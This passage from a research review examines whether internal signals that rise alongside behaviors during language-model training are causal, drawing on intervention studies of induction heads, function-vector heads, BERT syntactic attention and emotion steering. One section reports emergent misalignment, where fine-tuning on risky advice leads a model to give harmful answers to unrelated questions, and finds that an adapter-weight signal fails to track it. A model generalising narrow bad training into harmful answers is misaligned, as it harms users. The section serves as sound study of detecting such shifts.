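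Supporters can also point to *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023), which analyzed brain scans of 304 people and found that adding representations of upcoming words to a model's activations improved their fit to brain activity. But nearby words are related, so information about a later word can also help describe the current one. *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026) discusses work by Schönmann and colleagues and concludes that such statistical relationships could produce the apparent signal of future words.

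Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, tried to hold prediction constant. They used three GPT-2 models and scans of eight people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter book. They fine-tuned each model on other parts of the chapter, then measured how much scrambling the input words hurt next-word prediction and brain fit. They chose the stage of fine-tuning at which scrambling hurt prediction about as much as it did in the original model. If prediction affects brain fit linearly, its contribution cancels out in the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' drops in brain fit.

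A difference remained in two language areas, the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus, so something besides prediction and the meanings of individual words contributed to the fit. Merlin and Toneva suspect that it is information that depends on combinations of words. A study of concept directions could copy this design by choosing pairs of models that differ equally in general capability but unequally in the strength of the direction, then checking whether behavior differs more in the pairs where the strength differs more.

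## Co-emergence claims that were later tested by intervention

In four lines of work, researchers saw an internal measure and a behavior change together during training, and they or others then altered the model or its training to test the link. Only one, a study of steering, concerns concept directions. Two concern attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block, each with its own pattern of which tokens it draws information from. The fourth concerns the weights of an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train instead of the full model. The work on heads and adapters is still a useful precedent because its evidence also began with an internal measure and a behavior changing together.

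### Induction heads and a jump in in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of its input without changing its weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked it during the training of 34 transformers. They measured how much the prediction loss drops from the 50th to the 500th token of a text. A larger drop means the model gains more from the extra 450 tokens. Between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the drop in models with more than one layer grew from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) to about 0.4 nats, and then stayed there.

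Induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, formed in the same window. The researchers found them by giving each model a repeated random sequence of tokens and measuring how much of a head's attention went from each repeated token to the tokens that had followed its earlier occurrences. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning. Induction heads normally need two layers, because a head in an earlier layer has to add information about the preceding token to each token.

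Changes in individual predictions also fit the claim. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing the recurring name "Dursleys". They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" the previous two times.

Olsson and colleagues cautioned that they had only about 15 checkpoints for the large models, so two changes could easily fall in the same interval. They also noted that the models might have learned at that point to combine heads from different layers, which would allow induction heads and other useful mechanisms to form together.

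They therefore changed the architecture. An attention head selects tokens by comparing a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier one. In the altered models, each key was a mixture of a token's own key and the preceding token's:

k′ⱼ = σ(α) × kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) × kⱼ₋₁

Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. Because the key now contains information about the preceding token, a single layer is enough for induction. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier.

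Training time alone cannot explain why both changes moved. A shared cause is harder to rule out, because the new keys give every head information about the preceding token, and other mechanisms could use that information too.

Ablation gave more direct evidence in small attention-only models, where removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the measured in-context learning. The researchers had no ablations for their large models and described the evidence there as mainly correlational. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found an equally close link in a small model whose training can be described by 19 numbers. Three of those numbers together make up an induction head. With only these three allowed to change, the head still emerged, slightly earlier than in normal training.

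### Two definitions of in-context learning

In-context learning more commonly means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured this ability as few-shot accuracy in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, using prompts with ten solved examples and a new question. They call the earlier measure the token-loss difference.

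A model can do well on the token-loss difference and badly on few-shot tasks. For example, copying a name that recurs in a long document improves the token-loss difference, but it doesn't help a model that has seen "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing" complete "Egypt" with "Cairo".

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task in the prompt. To find the latter, they averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the head's output with the stored average. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer:

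score = P(correct, shuffled prompt with the head's output replaced) − P(correct, shuffled prompt)

In the Pythia models, induction heads emerged at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy started to rise at about when the induction heads appeared. A researcher going by onset alone would have attributed the rise to the induction heads and ruled out the function-vector heads because they appeared too late.

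Ablations in the fully trained models suggested the opposite. Removing function-vector heads generally lowered few-shot accuracy much more than removing induction heads, and the gap widened with model size. The two ablations had similar effects only in the smallest model.

The later parts of the curves contained a hint of this. Induction scores jumped early and then leveled off or declined slightly, while function-vector scores and few-shot accuracy kept rising gradually until the end of training. Comparing whole curves would have weakened the case for induction heads, but it would have been little evidence for function-vector heads, because gradual increases are common.

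The result was reversed for the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function-vector heads did. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three more models. Its results suggest that the split arose because, after the first few tokens, the damage from removing function-vector heads stayed roughly constant along the text, while the damage from removing induction heads grew.

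The token-loss difference is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, so an equal increase in both cancels out. If removing function-vector heads adds 0.3 nats at both tokens, the difference doesn't change. If removing induction heads adds 0.1 nats at the 50th token and 0.3 at the 500th, it falls by 0.2. The measure that Olsson and colleagues used therefore barely registers much of what function-vector heads contribute.

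### Ablation with exclusion

In earlier studies, few-shot accuracy fell when induction heads were ablated, and Yin and Steinhardt also saw a drop in their first round of ablations. They suspected that overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads was responsible. The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no overlap in seven models and 5 to 15% overlap in the other five. But in most models, function-vector heads still ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score.

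That becomes a problem when a researcher removes many heads. Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 heads, so the top 2% is about 20. A function-vector head at the 92nd percentile for induction ranks about 82nd. Removing the top 100 induction heads would remove it too, and the drop in accuracy would look like an effect of losing induction heads.

Yin and Steinhardt used ablation with exclusion to separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads. When they removed induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% for function vectors and removed the next-ranked induction head instead. They likewise skipped the top 2% for induction when removing function-vector heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt it substantially.

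Exclusion cannot show which function matters in a head that performs both. The function-vector group may also not be uniform. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) found that, in three Pythia models, some of these heads promote the answer and others work against it, so removing the whole group shows only their net effect.

Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that learning induction may help heads develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. The heads could instead be performing several functions at once, with their induction scores falling as their attention spreads, but Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely because ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still had a large effect.

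If induction is a stepping stone, induction heads may have supported few-shot learning at step 1,000 and lost that role by step 143,000. Their early rise together could then have reflected a causal link, but ablating only the finished model cannot show this. Olsson and colleagues had considered their case stronger for the moment of the jump than for the end of training.

A comparison across models can also miss a real effect. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) studied eight small models and found a non-significant rank correlation of 0.57 (p = 0.139) between each model's strongest induction score and how much it gained from context. Yet removing the strongest induction head significantly reduced copying from context in three of the models. All eight had strong induction heads, with scores from 0.869 to 0.978, so there was little variation to correlate.

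### Training models to copy less or more

Removing a head from a trained model doesn't show whether other abilities could have developed without it. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by changing the training objective. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one, they ignored the loss on any token that completed a repeated pair, since an induction head could predict it by copying. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens from that model's loss.

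The change greatly weakened copying. At step 5,000, the normal model continued a repeated random sequence with 93.7% accuracy and the altered one with 13.3%. A third model, trained while ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens, scored 93.5%, so the reduced training signal wasn't the cause. In the normal model, 12 of 128 heads reached an induction score above 80%, most of them suddenly and early in training. In the altered model only one did, and it developed gradually.

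The altered model could still learn from few-shot examples. On 34 tasks where the model has to produce the answer itself, such as naming a capital, the normal model averaged 20.6% accuracy and the altered one 19.5%. But in some tasks the correct answer also appeared among the examples, so a model could score by copying it. Without those cases, the normal model scored 15.1% and the altered one 22.1%. Both began to improve at similar points in training.

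The sudden jump therefore wasn't a precondition for this kind of learning. The token-loss difference jumped only in the normal model, and even there the jump disappeared when the researchers measured the difference on tokens that copying cannot predict. This helps to reconcile the result with the altered-key experiment, in which Olsson and colleagues moved induction heads and the token-loss difference together. Because that difference mostly reflects copying, their experiment supports a narrower claim than one about in-context learning in general.

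Function-vector heads also formed in the altered model and still mattered for its accuracy. This counts against a strong version of the stepping-stone idea, in which function-vector heads can develop only after a burst of strong induction heads. A weak version remains possible because some induction-like attention survived. The main comparison used one seed per condition, but two further seeds and a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

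In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) ran the opposite experiment and encouraged induction. They inserted short random sequences, each repeated once, into the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers and somewhat more of them formed. Few-shot performance didn't consistently improve. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on simple few-shot tasks, but it also had the stronger induction heads, so this comparison doesn't separate induction strength from few-shot performance.

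They then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, or the same number of random heads, and measured the relative change in few-shot accuracy on these tasks.

| Model size | Natural text, induction heads removed | Natural text, random heads removed | Copying added, induction heads removed | Copying added, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
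| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Sabry and Belz conclude that models trained on natural text depend more on their induction heads than models trained with copying text added, even though the added text made these heads more visible in the smaller models. They are right to distinguish visible mechanisms from necessary ones, but their table only partly supports the comparison. At 0.5 billion parameters, removing induction heads does 10.4 points more damage than removing random heads in the natural-text model and 14.1 points more in the model with copying added, which is the opposite of their conclusion. Removing random heads also raised one model's score by 17%, which suggests considerable noise. Some of the damage may also come from function-vector heads, which were not excluded.

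### Syntactic attention in BERT

In a study of BERT by Chen and colleagues, two read-only tests disagreed. BERT is a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, and some of its attention heads specialize in grammatical relations. In "The tired dog sleeps", one head may connect "tired" with "dog" and another "dog" with "sleeps". The researchers scored this structure by taking the best head for each type of relation and counting how often its strongest attention fell on the grammatically linked word.

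They trained BERT with three seeds. In each run, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The structure score jumped at the start of this drop, and accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, began its sharp rise slightly later. One would expect this order if grammar depended on the structure.

Across the 25 finished MultiBERTs models, however, they found no significant correlation between the structure score and either BLiMP accuracy or loss. They report R² values of −317 and −2,821, which cannot be squared correlations because those lie between 0 and 1. Negative values this large probably come from treating one measure as a direct prediction of the other without fitting a line. The scatter plot is therefore better evidence than these values. Even a correct calculation would have limited power, because with 25 models a correlation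 must exceed about 0.40 to be significant at the 5% level.

To test the link directly, they added a term to the training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ penalizes such attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps.

| Training | Prediction loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
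| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Structure rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Structure penalized throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Structure penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

When the researchers kept the penalty on throughout training, neither the structure nor the sharp rise in grammar scores appeared. When they applied it only temporarily, they could shift the structure's onset, and grammar scores still rose after it. The second result is the stronger one, because a general loss of quality could lower grammar scores but wouldn't obviously make one onset follow the other. If they kept the penalty on long enough before removing it, the jump in structure never came.

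### How timing, seeds and intervention can all be right

The three results are consistent if a model needs a certain amount of structure to improve at grammar and more structure doesn't help. Suppose BLiMP accuracy is 0.67 when the structure score is below 0.3 and 0.74 when it is higher. During a single run, grammar would improve soon after the score passed 0.3. Finished models that score between 0.4 and 0.5 would all have passed the threshold, so the differences between their scores wouldn't affect accuracy and the correlation across seeds would be zero. Holding the score at 0.1 throughout training would prevent the improvement.

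Two observations support this reading. In the models with rewarded structure, grammar accuracy began to rise sharply before the structure score had leveled off, and those models ended with the same grammar accuracy as normal ones. Chen and colleagues also mention that models may later develop other ways to represent some of the same information, which would also weaken the correlation among finished models.

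"Necessary" is still a strong word for this result. Guessing gives a BLiMP accuracy of 0.5, so the models without the structure kept about 70% of the normal models' advantage over chance. The 0.07 difference is only about two standard errors. The penalty also raised the prediction loss and blocked attention between linked words for any purpose, so it may have removed more than the structure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the cause could be something closely associated with the structure.

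The seed comparison is a reason for caution in treating a missing correlation as evidence against a concept direction. If every finished model separates harmful from harmless requests well enough to refuse the harmful ones, small differences in AUROC needn't predict which model refuses more often. A correlation can appear only if some of the models fall below the level of separation that refusal requires.

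### When steering starts to work

She et al. compared the success of steering interventions with a measure of concept directions that does not alter the model. At each checkpoint of the Crystal model, they refitted a direction for a concept and projected new examples onto it. For anger, the scores looked like noise in every layer until 48% of the way through training. The upper layers scored above 0.8 after 68%, when steering toward anger also began to work.

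Steering worked earlier in training for anger and fear than for sadness, surprise and disgust, for which the effect was still unclear at the end of training. The directions for concepts that became steerable earlier also tended to turn abruptly between checkpoints earlier. Because all the concepts come from the same run, this pattern is better evidence of a link than one pair of curves that rise together.

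For multiple-choice questions, the researchers identified the checkpoint with the largest increase in score between neighboring layers and compared it with the point at which steering toward correct answers started to raise accuracy. They expressed both as percentages of pretraining.

| Dataset | Largest increase between layers | Steering raises accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 63% | 65% |
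| RACE | 93% | 90% |
| ARC-Challenge | 99% | 99% |
| ARC-Easy | 100% | 98% |

The dates differ by at most three points, and their correlation is above 0.99. But there are only four datasets, and on three of them both dates fall in the last tenth of training. Any measure that tends to peak near the end would match those three, so OpenBookQA provides most of the evidence. The score also doesn't give advance warning that steering will work, because on two of the datasets steering worked before the increase peaked. Running the same comparison with placebo concepts would show how unusual such close matches are.

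She and colleagues also fine-tuned every checkpoint before measuring it, using a tenth of the conversation data for the finished chat model, because the base model's replies could be unusable. For example, when told "You are stupid, I do not like you anymore", it replied by announcing a new music album. Fine-tuning made the replies usable and raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge by at most 2.7 percentage points at any checkpoint, so it probably added little knowledge.

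Even so, the 68% figure applies to pretraining checkpoints after brief fine-tuning. It doesn't show when the original checkpoints became steerable, or whether the early ones learned less from the conversations. Activations logged during pretraining would come from different models than the ones She and colleagues steered.

Their method of scoring anger may also make the estimated dates too late. ChatGPT rated each reply against a steered reply from the finished chat model, which counted as 10 out of 10, so earlier checkpoints could lose points for expressing anger differently. The researchers also used the same steering strength throughout, although the best strength can depend on the size of a model's activations.

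The read-only score tracked susceptibility to steering, the behavior in this study, fairly well. It was a poor indicator of whether the model could express anger. The model already did so at earlier checkpoints when prompted, so using the score to date that ability would have placed it too late.

### Emergent misalignment and a turn in adapter weights

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to replicate both the behavior and a reported internal sign of it. By their account, Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the behavior with a minimal adapter and found that the shift from aligned to misaligned behavior was sharp and coincided with a turn in the adapter's weights.

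This adapter consists of two vectors, A and B, and the model adds their product to one of its existing weight matrices. To detect a turn at step t, the researchers take the vector v at that step and five steps to either side, and compute

cos(vₜ₋₅ − vₜ, vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

If the vector moves from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (2, 0), the differences from the middle point to the first and last points are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and their cosine is −1. If it moves from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (1, 1), the right-angle turn gives a cosine of 0. A complete reversal gives +1. The measure describes how the weights move during fine-tuning, so it can't be computed from activations alone.

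Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three phases, on risky advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They also ran the experiment with the two kinds of advice swapped, and repeated it with a larger adapter. To measure behavior, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another language model rate how aligned and coherent each answer was. Switching the data back and forth is a good test because a genuine sign of misalignment should change each time the behavior does.

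The adapter's weights turned sharply near step 200 of the first phase, but the turn didn't match the change in misalignment. The later phases had no similarly sharp turn, although the model returned to aligned behavior at the start of the second phase. The measure of turning rose and fell throughout, with larger swings in later phases.

This negative result is useful but limited, because it comes from a single base model and mostly from one dataset, and the researchers give no correlation between the turn and the behavior. They also compare the turn in the minimal adapter with misalignment rates from the larger one, though they say the pattern was similar in both. The result doesn't rule out other internal causes. Rao and colleagues cite *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which identified features of a "misaligned persona" whose activation controls the behavior.

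The behavior also depended on the length of the answers in the data. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice were enough to restore aligned behavior, and the model then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round made the model misaligned again. Anyone who matched an internal measure to the original curve might have been explaining an effect of answer length.

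### What read-only access would have got wrong

| Case | What the match suggested | What the manipulation showed | Likely error with read-only access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and the token-loss difference | Induction heads produce in-context learning | Changing the architecture moved both, and removing the heads from small attention-only models removed most of the effect | Extending a result about copying to few-shot learning in large models |
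| Induction heads and few-shot accuracy | Induction heads drive it, since both start to rise near step 1,000 | Finished models depend mainly on function-vector heads, and few-shot learning can develop with much weaker copying | Choosing the wrong heads and rejecting the right ones for appearing too late |
| Syntactic attention and grammar | Timing suggested a link, while finished models with different seeds suggested none | Penalizing the structure prevented the sharp rise in grammar and lowered final accuracy somewhat | Dismissing the structure because of the missing correlation across seeds |
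| Emotion directions and steering | Directions become clear at about the time steering starts to work | Steering toward anger worked from about 68% of training, in checkpoints that had first been through fine-tuning | Dating the ability to express anger too late |
| Adapter weights and emergent misalignment | A sharp turn in the weights marks the change in behavior | Switching the training data changed the behavior again without a similar turn | Relying on a warning sign that misses later changes |
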